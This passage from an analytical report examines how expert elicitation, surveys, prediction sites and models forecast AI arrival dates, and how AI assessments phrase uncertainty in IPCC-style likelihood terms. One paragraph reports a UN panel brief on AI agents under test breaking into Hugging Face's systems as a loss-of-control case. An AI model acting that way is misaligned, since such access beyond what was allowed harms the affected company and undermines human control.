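With a correlation of 0.25, even a thousand questions would provide less information than 15 independent ones, and with 0.5 the limit is about seven. Organisers should therefore mix questions on AI tests with others on hiring, construction, regulation and older technologies. They could also apply Calleo's correction to the scores, although conclusions about individual experts depend on how they model the shared cause.

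Seed questions about AI could also reward the wrong kind of knowledge. An employee of an AI company who has seen unreleased results may predict the company's next test scores well. Such an employee deserves more weight on questions about next year but has not shown any special insight into 2040.

### From next year's questions to distant dates

Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter. Cross-validation can't test this fully, because it uses some seed questions to predict performance on others. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that organisers rarely get to observe the quantities they want, which is why they need experts. The ice-sheet experts, for example, were weighted by their performance on questions with known answers and then gave estimates for 2300.

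*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that good calibration is hard for events that nobody has observed and that depend on poorly understood processes. The arrival of AI that is better than every human expert fits this description at least as well as the collapse of an ice sheet. A forecaster can do well over one year by extending current trends, but forecasting a date decades away requires judging whether those trends will stop.

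Some forecasting skills probably carry over from near-term to distant questions. People who repeatedly give ranges that are too narrow for next year's events will probably do the same for 2040. A good record of setting ranges is therefore some evidence about distant forecasts, and much stronger evidence than a good record of knowing AI news. This limited carryover is another reason to use seed questions to remove the worst forecasters and then weight the rest equally. It also limits how far past accuracy could justify putting one forecaster's distribution in the IPCC-style inner set and another's outside it.

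A panel could gather better evidence by repeating the exercise. Scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat judged the hazards of its volcano in more than 70 elicitations over 14 years, and Bamber and colleagues report that the method performed consistently. An AI panel that met every six months could score its forecasts for one, three and five years ahead as they came due, and check whether the experts who were accurate at one year were also accurate at three and five. It could also copy a precaution from European nuclear safety. The authorities there had two separate teams recruit different experts and run the same protocol, and the results largely agreed. If two AI teams got very different results, ministers would know that the date depended on which experts were chosen.

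### Elicitations on AI risk

Recent elicitations on AI have mostly asked what would follow if AI reached a certain level of capability, rather than when it would. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that an imagined language model could solve on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The experts then used the IDEA protocol to estimate the probability that a criminal group with access to that model would successfully develop and deploy malware.

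This conditional form suits AI because the experts answer a question about crime, which they know, and leave the pace of AI progress to others. Someone can later combine their answer with a separate forecast of when models will solve such tasks, and update either without redoing the other. The link between a test and the real world still depends on judgment, since a model might solve isolated hacking exercises but be of little help in a long attack.

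The approach quickly becomes laborious. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also used a two-round version of IDEA. Its model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses had ten risk factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so a full set would have required every expert to give 50 best guesses, with a range and written reasons for each. To reduce the work, the organisers skipped any factor whose probability was already at least 85% without AI's help, since AI could raise it only a little. Morgan warned that elicitation is not a low-effort alternative, and tired experts may give careless answers near the end.

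*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tries to remove that burden by having language models play all the experts and the mediator. Each simulated expert receives a persona, makes an estimate with a range and reasons, reads feedback from the rest of the panel, and revises. Organisers can rerun the whole panel after changing one input, which would be almost impossible with busy humans. They could, for example, try ten wordings of a milestone and see which ones shift the estimated date before asking any people.

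Simulated experts are much less convincing as a source of the date itself. Different personas running on the same model share its training and probably many of its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who trained separately. Organisers would also have to score such a panel on events after the model's training ended, because the model might otherwise remember the answers to the seed questions.

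## What AI forecasts say and how they have fared

Few published AI arrival dates come from formal elicitation. Most come from ordinary surveys, panels that answer new questions every few months, prediction websites, and models built by small groups. An AI panel would have to summarise all of these sources, whose dates run from 2027 to 2116.

### What AI researchers say

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% of the people contacted took part. A journal published the paper in October 2025, so readers can easily mistake the answers for more recent ones.

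For high-level machine intelligence, they asked 1,714 researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to assume that science continued without major disruption. Each gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ to each person's three points and averaged the n curves:

F(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(t).

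The curve of average probability reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, though 2047 may not be the typical respondent's own median.

The answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The others gave its probability by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both forms describe the same probability curve, but the answers reached 50% in 17 years when people named years and in 34 when they gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weighted them equally. Their date of 2047 falls between the dates the two forms give separately, roughly 2040 and 2057.

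A separate question, with 774 respondents, concerned full automation of labour. The average curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so the later date for this milestone should not reflect the time employers take to adopt the machines, although Sarma and colleagues describe it that way. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, so the two dates ought to be close.

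Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap. Respondents asked about labour had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of obstacles. They also weren't told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Some may have thought about adoption despite being told not to.

The date of 2116 also depends on how the curves were fitted. Respondents who gave probabilities for set dates usually gave none for years after 2073, so the shape of the fitted curve determined the later probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment. If a panel quoted 2116, the date would reflect those judgments as well as the opinions of the researchers surveyed.

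*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a newer edition of the AI Impacts survey, conducted in late 2024. Its subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Most people still quote the 2047 figure, but it reflects what researchers believed three years ago.

Older surveys show that experts' central dates have shifted over time. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents to a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973 thought something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, from a survey in 2012 and 2013. In the series that Grace and colleagues run, the average forecast was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also reported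 2060, from a separate survey in 2019.

### A standing panel and a prediction website

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The forecasts concern AI that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

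Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The words "assuming that it happens" are easy to lose. To get the overall chance by a given year, a reader has to multiply by 0.8:

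- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall probability therefore reaches 50% in about 2057, if the experts' probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. The date is approximate, because the 80% and the dates are medians that may come from different people. Still, a minister who hears "experts expect AGI by 2050" would think they expect it about seven years earlier than they do.

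Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions from volunteers, has long-running questions about AGI. One requires a single system to pass a demanding conversation test, do well on exams and coding problems, and assemble a complicated model car. A forecaster could expect the first two within about a year and still give a late date because of the car. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on criteria like these have shortened from 50 years away to five years from 2025, even when the criteria include robotics. Language models drafted most of their review and people checked it, so it is better evidence that forecasts have shortened than of when AGI will arrive.

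### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project publishes the earliest dates of these sources and explains its calculations in the most detail. In August, Lifland and colleagues set out a simple version of their model for the Automated Coder. It starts from uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. If u₀ is the uplift today, d the time in which uplift minus one doubles, and u* the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, the wait is

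t = d × log₂[(u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. On these estimates, reaching the target would take 5 × log₂(19) months, or about 21, which gives a date of May 2028. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work, and Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027.

Small changes to the inputs change the forecast date a lot. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the simple formula gives November 2027. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is about 44 months, until spring 2030. Nobody has measured today's uplift well enough to rule out much of that range.

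The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement lends the date some support, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the group conceded that its existing views might have influenced those choices. Lifland moved his own forecast later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

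In November, after METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland and colleagues used several quick methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027. Extending self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. They also ran their existing model, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027.

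That last figure is the least trustworthy because it comes from a small and unusual part of a model that METR's findings had just contradicted. Several of the quick methods also rely on what Anthropic and its staff report about their own work, so the methods are less independent than they look. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### How much of the disagreement is real

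| Source | When asked | Milestone | 50% date | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI by majority view of the panel, if before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
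| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | 80% chance before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 | AI that beats top experts: 35–65% before 2028 |

Question wording accounts for some of the largest differences between forecasts. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years, and asking for probabilities instead of years moved it by 17 years. The respondents were researchers from the same population, surveyed at the same time, so different knowledge of AI can't explain these gaps.

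Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the 100 most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a subject that attracts people who think AGI is achievable. This group also had the highest response rate, and the AGI groups gave the earliest dates. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the other researchers.

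But differences in wording can't explain the gap between the expert panel and the AI Futures Project. The panel's definition of AGI requires an AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals at most of their tasks. The AI Futures Project's top-expert milestone is harder because the AI must match the best people at virtually everything. Yet the panel's date for its easier milestone is about two decades later.

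Part of that gap comes from different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows AI down, while the panel had to allow for regulation, war and the time its own members would take to agree. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. These differences might account for several years but are unlikely to account for twenty. Most of the rest is probably disagreement about whether automated research will speed up progress as much as the AI Futures Project expects.

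Even close colleagues disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, although they had built the same model and used the same definition. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often disagree widely.

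Resolving such disputes would still leave a wide range of dates. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts on all the questions the institute's panel had answered. About half of the total variation came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If those are halves of the variance, complete agreement among the experts would narrow the standard deviation by only 29%.

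### The record on questions that have resolved

The clearest test of AI forecasts so far has been how well they predicted AI's scores in exams and competitions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks and some nearer events. The institute scored the first of the nearer-term forecasts in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

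The institute also scored predictions for three test sets, including MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Across these and the olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Lifland had already written in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU.

Four surprises are a small sample, and they may share one cause because the mathematical and exam questions were related. Still, they show that skill at predicting world events carried over poorly to predicting AI progress. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on near-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the tournament results are little help in deciding whose forecasts of distant AI arrival dates to trust.

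More recent results are mostly similar. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared a range of forecasts with what had happened by October. These included forecasts that Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had made for the institute's panel.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 94% by September 2026 |
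| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

One year-end forecast from a spring 2026 survey of experts was nearly met before the survey closed. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

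Mathematics produced the largest errors. In 2023, the average forecast was that in 27 years AI would be able to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. Todd reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's proposed solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The institute's panel did better. Murphy and colleagues report that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

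Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. He had expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, and it didn't. He had also misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equivalent rise from 10% leads to 20%, but he had instinctively expected about 12%.

Some developments did not come earlier than forecast. Most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He judges that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that things they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. However, Todd chose which forecasts to compare, so his overall verdict is weaker evidence than one based on a complete list drawn up in advance.

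*AI 2027* is the main example of a scenario that ran ahead of events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, or 75% when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories. By August they put the pace at 70 to 90%. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen. But it underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

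The two forecasters graded their own work, although they published their method and included failures. Slower progress than the scenario predicted also doesn't prove that their median dates were too early, because the scenario followed the path they considered most likely, and their medians were later than the scenario's dates.

### Why nobody can score the arrival dates yet

Some old predictions have already proved wrong. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Current forecasts are harder to judge because they spread probability over decades and the milestones haven't been reached.

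A year without AGI is very weak evidence about whose forecasts are better. In the forecast that Ord reported, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive by the end of 2028. A hypothetical sceptic might give it 5%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the result favours the sceptic's forecast by only 95/73, or 1.3 to one. If it has arrived, the result favours Kokotajlo's forecast by 27/5, or 5.4 to one. An arrival would be much stronger evidence, but by then it may be too late to use the more accurate forecaster's predictions.

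People could also disagree about whether a forecast came true. Anyone who accepts the argument, published in *Nature* in February, that today's systems already qualify as AGI could score most surveys now and would find their dates far too late. Someone who uses the surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence would say that they can't be scored yet. The institute's panel settles the question by a majority vote of its members, but this means it has to forecast how they will vote as well as how the technology will develop.

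Forecasts of narrower milestones can be tested sooner. One such milestone is the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for it, published in August, ends in April 2030. If the milestone hasn't been reached by then, that will be much stronger evidence against his forecasting than one more year without AGI would be.

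### Whether the errors run in one direction

The oldest evidence suggests that people expect AI too soon. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to predictions that had already failed. The researchers surveyed in 1973 were more cautious. They expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more, which has been correct so far.

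Since 2022, forecasts have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. AI companies trained better models faster than forecasters expected, which raised mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together. Because these misses share a cause, a dozen of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones, as with Calleo's seed questions.

The two forecasters have not revised their AGI forecasts in a consistent direction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians over eight years.

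| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The 2018 entry is a rough conversion from a 30% chance by 2040. By November 2026, both saw at least a 35% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had moved his date later over the course of 2025, then moved it earlier again within a year.

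*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks several other forecasters, who followed a similar path. Their dates mostly moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, when only Todd moved his date earlier. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Forecasters who share information will often move their dates together, but a minister who assumed in 2024 that dates would keep getting earlier would have been wrong throughout 2025.

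Surveys give another reason to be careful about correcting distant dates. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, and those dates moved by an average of one year, with 11 of them becoming later. Researchers had barely changed their minds about these steps toward high-level machine intelligence, which suggests that its distant date rests on mood as much as on evidence.

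An AI panel would therefore be justified in raising forecasts of test scores and giving more weight to early dates for milestones that depend on similar skills, such as the Automated Coder. It has less reason to give more weight to early dates for full automation of labour. Forecasters who failed to predict the gains in mathematics were still right about employment, and nobody has yet shown that errors in forecasting test scores predict errors in forecasting full automation.

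## How AI assessments word the future, and the same claims in IPCC terms

Two international groups of experts now assess AI for governments, much as the IPCC assesses climate research. Both draw on expert forecasts, but they mostly describe AI's future in ordinary words such as "plausible" and "long-term", so readers have to supply the dates and probabilities.

### Four plausible futures for 2030

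The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report's chapter on AI in 2030 presents four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
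|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct its own errors | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many professional tasks lasting a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
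| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and works towards broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and add that experts have little consensus about which is most likely. Like Kent's "possible", "plausible" commits its user to almost nothing about probability, so forecasters with very different estimates could both apply it to the fourth scenario. In January, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI would match top human experts by the end of 2030, which is roughly the fourth scenario without the robots. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a similar milestone only about a 20% chance by 2039.

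The same chapter does give probabilities, but for narrower questions. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on the undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath test by 2027, and the same chance that it would score 75% by 2030. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. In IPCC terms, those are "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Bengio and colleagues then report that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They don't specify which forecasters, but they must mean the superforecasters, because the experts' estimate was already 20%.

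This division between numbers for narrow questions and words for broad ones resembles the IPCC's practice of giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes. The chapter also lists limited scientific evidence among the main obstacles to forecasting AI's capabilities. On the IPCC's grid, limited evidence and low agreement would allow authors to report only those two judgments. Bengio and colleagues therefore did roughly what the IPCC's rules would have required. But they didn't explain why the scenarios have no probabilities, so a minister can't tell whether they were unable to estimate any or chose not to.

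The word "likely" is a bigger problem. In the summary, AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", with no year attached. "Likely" also describes a guess about the present, that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and a forecast that energy shortages won't stop the growth of computing power before the end of the decade. Neither the summary nor the chapter on 2030 ties the word to a probability. A reader used to IPCC reports would take each claim to be at least 66% probable, but the intended probability may be 60% in one place and 95% in another.

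Events have since tested both kinds of statement. By July 2026, the best FrontierMath score was 88%, on a set that included research-level problems. The experts' median forecast for 2030 therefore proved too low within months, and readers can measure the error. The "progress stalls" scenario has also become less plausible. It assumes that AI's capabilities stay largely unchanged after 2025, but the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time rose from about 30 minutes in the report to 3.1 hours in METR's May result. Readers can't tell how much less plausible a stall has become, because nobody had stated how plausible it was.

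### The UN panel's undated list

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel has 40 members, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. In its preliminary report, published in July, the panel (2026) sorted possible developments into three periods. For the short term, it listed larger models, mainstream use of reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) and early agents that handle real-world tasks. For the medium term, it listed causal reasoning, networks of agents, robots, mature tools for inspecting AI models and established rules for governing them. For the long term, it listed agents that improve themselves and progress that accelerates exponentially.

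The panel attached no years to these periods, whereas the IPCC defined its "near term" as 2021 to 2040. If Kokotajlo is right, everything on the panel's list could fall within that period, but if slower forecasts are right, the long-term items might come well after it. That difference would matter to an official planning a ten-year budget.

Some of the list was out of date when it appeared. In February, Bengio and colleagues had already described reasoning models as mainstream. The panel cited reports that AI developers were using AI to write 75% of their new code, and said some forecasters expected the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress. That is at least an early form of the self-improvement that the panel placed in the long term. The list also mixes forecasts with hopes, since whether rules become established depends on what the governments reading the report decide.

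The list is disputed even if it is read only as a claim about the order of events. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, which would put self-improvement ahead of several of the panel's medium-term items.

The report has no likelihood scale or confidence ratings, and the panel gave no reason for leaving them out. Lack of time may be one reason, since the members first met in March, and the need for a text that all 40 could broadly support may be another. According to its disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell which points the members disagree on. This is a serious gap, because the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The IPCC's agreement ratings would help it do that, even without probabilities.

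The panel did give numbers for economics. It cited a large study in which economists, AI researchers and superforecasters estimated AI's effect on US total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. In the main text, the panel describes the median estimate of 1.2% a year by 2030 as AI's contribution to this growth, but in the footnote it describes the same figure as the total growth, which would include every other cause. This inconsistency shows that a percentage can mislead as easily as the word "likely" if authors don't keep its definition fixed.

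In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen later. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat uncertainty about one as evidence that people will stay in control. This careful wording gives a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention no indication of how probable the panel thinks a severe case is.

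The next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The plans in the July report include more thematic briefs but no work on uncertainty language. The panel could probably adopt a scheme for such language without waiting for governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the resolution that created the panel did not specify how it would define its working methods, whereas member governments set the IPCC's procedures. A thematic brief would be the quickest way to publish a revised forecast of arrival dates after news like METR's November findings, but briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

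The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the AI panel as an "early-warning system". Flood forecasters tell people roughly when the water will arrive and how sure they are. The AI panel can't be nearly as precise, but it could at least specify what period it means by "long-term".

### How dates change in the press

Published forecast dates often reach the public in a different form. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed the forecast in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project replied that the articles contained substantial errors. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied that the group was once confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post had also attributed the default forecast on the group's website to Kokotajlo, but it used Lifland's estimates.

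One error was to compare the most probable year in Kokotajlo's old forecast with the median year in his new one. How far his date appears to have moved depends on which years a journalist compares.

| Comparison | Old forecast (April 2025) | New forecast (January 2026) | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable year with most probable year | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
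| Most probable year with median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |

The group accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most probable year. Putting the most probable year in the scenario's title probably made the problem worse. The group has since made Kokotajlo's estimates the website's default and added an explanation to the scenario's foreword.

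A likelihood term would not have prevented this mistake, because the journalists compared two different statistics. Stating the probability for a fixed date would have made the comparison much easier. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median implied at least a 50% chance of AI that matches top experts by the end of 2028. In January 2026 the figure was 27%, and by November it had risen above 50%. With the date fixed, readers can see that Kokotajlo became less confident of an early arrival and then more confident again.

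Hedges can also disappear in summaries and news reports. The UN panel listed self-improving AI under "possible" trajectories, but Olivia Le Poidevin reported that the panel "foresees" it. The panel had already dropped the word "possible" in the summary at the top of its chapter, where it wrote that the field was advancing towards agent networks and "ultimately" self-improving systems. An author who wants to preserve a hedge should put it in the sentence that people are most likely to quote.

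Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a stronger phrase in February 2025, when he wrote that AI amounting to a country of geniuses would exist "almost certainly no later than 2030". This makes 2030 the latest likely date, so most of the probability must fall earlier, but a listener who remembers only "2030" will take it as the expected date. The strength of the claim is also unclear. Kent's table put "almost certain" at about 93%, while the closest IPCC term, "virtually certain", means at least 99%. Still, events can count heavily against Amodei's claim, which is an advantage over "plausible" and "could well". If nothing like this AI exists at the end of 2030, people will have good reason to trust the next such forecast less.

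### The proposal to adopt the IPCC's terms

One proposal is that AI safety researchers use the IPCC's likelihood terms in position papers and other public writing, especially about risk. The argument is that most people who misunderstand such claims do so in good faith, because they aren't used to thinking in probabilities, and that consistent terms would help them. The IPCC's list is an obvious choice because people in other fields already know it and IPCC authors have used it for decades to write about climate change, a subject of fierce public argument. Researchers would still give numbers where they could, and they wouldn't be expected to consult the list for casual conversation.

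The proposal's author worried that the scale is too coarse at the extremes, since AI researchers sometimes need to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%. Arrival dates need finer terms closer to the middle, because few forecasters give 99.99% to any date, but many give probabilities between 10% and 60%, where the IPCC has only a few broad terms.

Most readers still misinterpret terms such as "very likely", so the scheme's survival through decades of controversy is also weaker evidence for it than it sounds. A reviewer of the proposal suggested printing the range or estimate in brackets after each term, as in "likely (75%)". Readers would then need no table of definitions, and they could see that the author had a particular number in mind. The experiments with readers strongly support including the numbers. Authors could also use other phrases where they sound more natural, because the number would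 give the meaning, but the IPCC's list of terms would then add little.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's reply to the press similarly suggested choosing forecasting words consistently from a list like Kent's. Neither suggestion addresses the newspapers' problem, because a list of probability words doesn't show whether "2027" is a median or a most probable year.

### Kokotajlo's forecast in IPCC terms

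Kokotajlo's January forecast is now out of date, but it is a good test of the IPCC's language because it gives a separate probability for each US presidential term. Added up, those probabilities give a 28% chance of AI that matches top experts by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037.

| When the milestone arrives | Probability | IPCC terms that fit | US intelligence term |
|---|---|---|---|
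| By January 2029 | 28% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| By January 2033 | 63% | About as likely as not; more likely than not | Likely |
| By January 2037 | 76% | Likely; more likely than not | Likely |
| Between January 2029 and January 2033 | 35% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| After January 2037, or never | 24% | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The IPCC advises using the most informative term, so 76% becomes "likely". The choice is harder for 63%, because "about as likely as not" covers a narrower range but "more likely than not" places the forecast above 50%. A minister might respond differently to each. Using both terms would narrow the range to 50–66%, but the sentence would seem to contradict itself, so few readers would work that out.

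The terms also depend on the exact date. The 63% is only three percentage points short of "likely", and the curve would have crossed that threshold in 2033. The chance of arrival would have stopped being "unlikely" around the middle of 2029, when it passed 33%. A writer could therefore use the same curve to call arrival "likely by 2034" to sound alarming or "unlikely by early 2029" to sound calm, and either description would be accurate. A panel can guard against this by fixing its dates before it sees the forecasts and keeping the same dates in every edition.

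Even with fixed dates, the same IPCC terms can describe quite different forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives 11%, 51% and 89% for the three dates, and another gives 32%, 65% and 67%. Both would write "unlikely", "more likely than not" and "likely". But the first forecaster leaves an 11% chance that the milestone comes after January 2037 or never, while the second leaves 33%. The second also considers arrival by January 2029 almost three times as probable. These differences could affect emergency planning and long-term investment.

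If the forecast followed the reviewer's suggestion and put the number first, as the results of the European food safety experiment support, it would read "a 28% chance (unlikely) by January 2029, a 63% chance (more likely than not) by January 2033 and a 76% chance (likely) by January 2037". This is clear, but the words in brackets could be cut. "Unlikely" might even mislead, because the experiments by Juanchich and colleagues suggest that some readers would take it to mean that other experts disagree with the forecast.

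The AI Futures Project's November forecast fits the IPCC's scale better, because its 35 to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 almost exactly matches the range for "about as likely as not". Within a year, the description of a similar milestone went from "unlikely" before 2029 to "about as likely as not" before 2028.

### Whether the IPCC's rules allow these terms

So far the translation has used only the IPCC's list of terms, without its stricter rules for using them. Under those rules, a team of authors would first have to rate the evidence and the level of agreement on this milestone.

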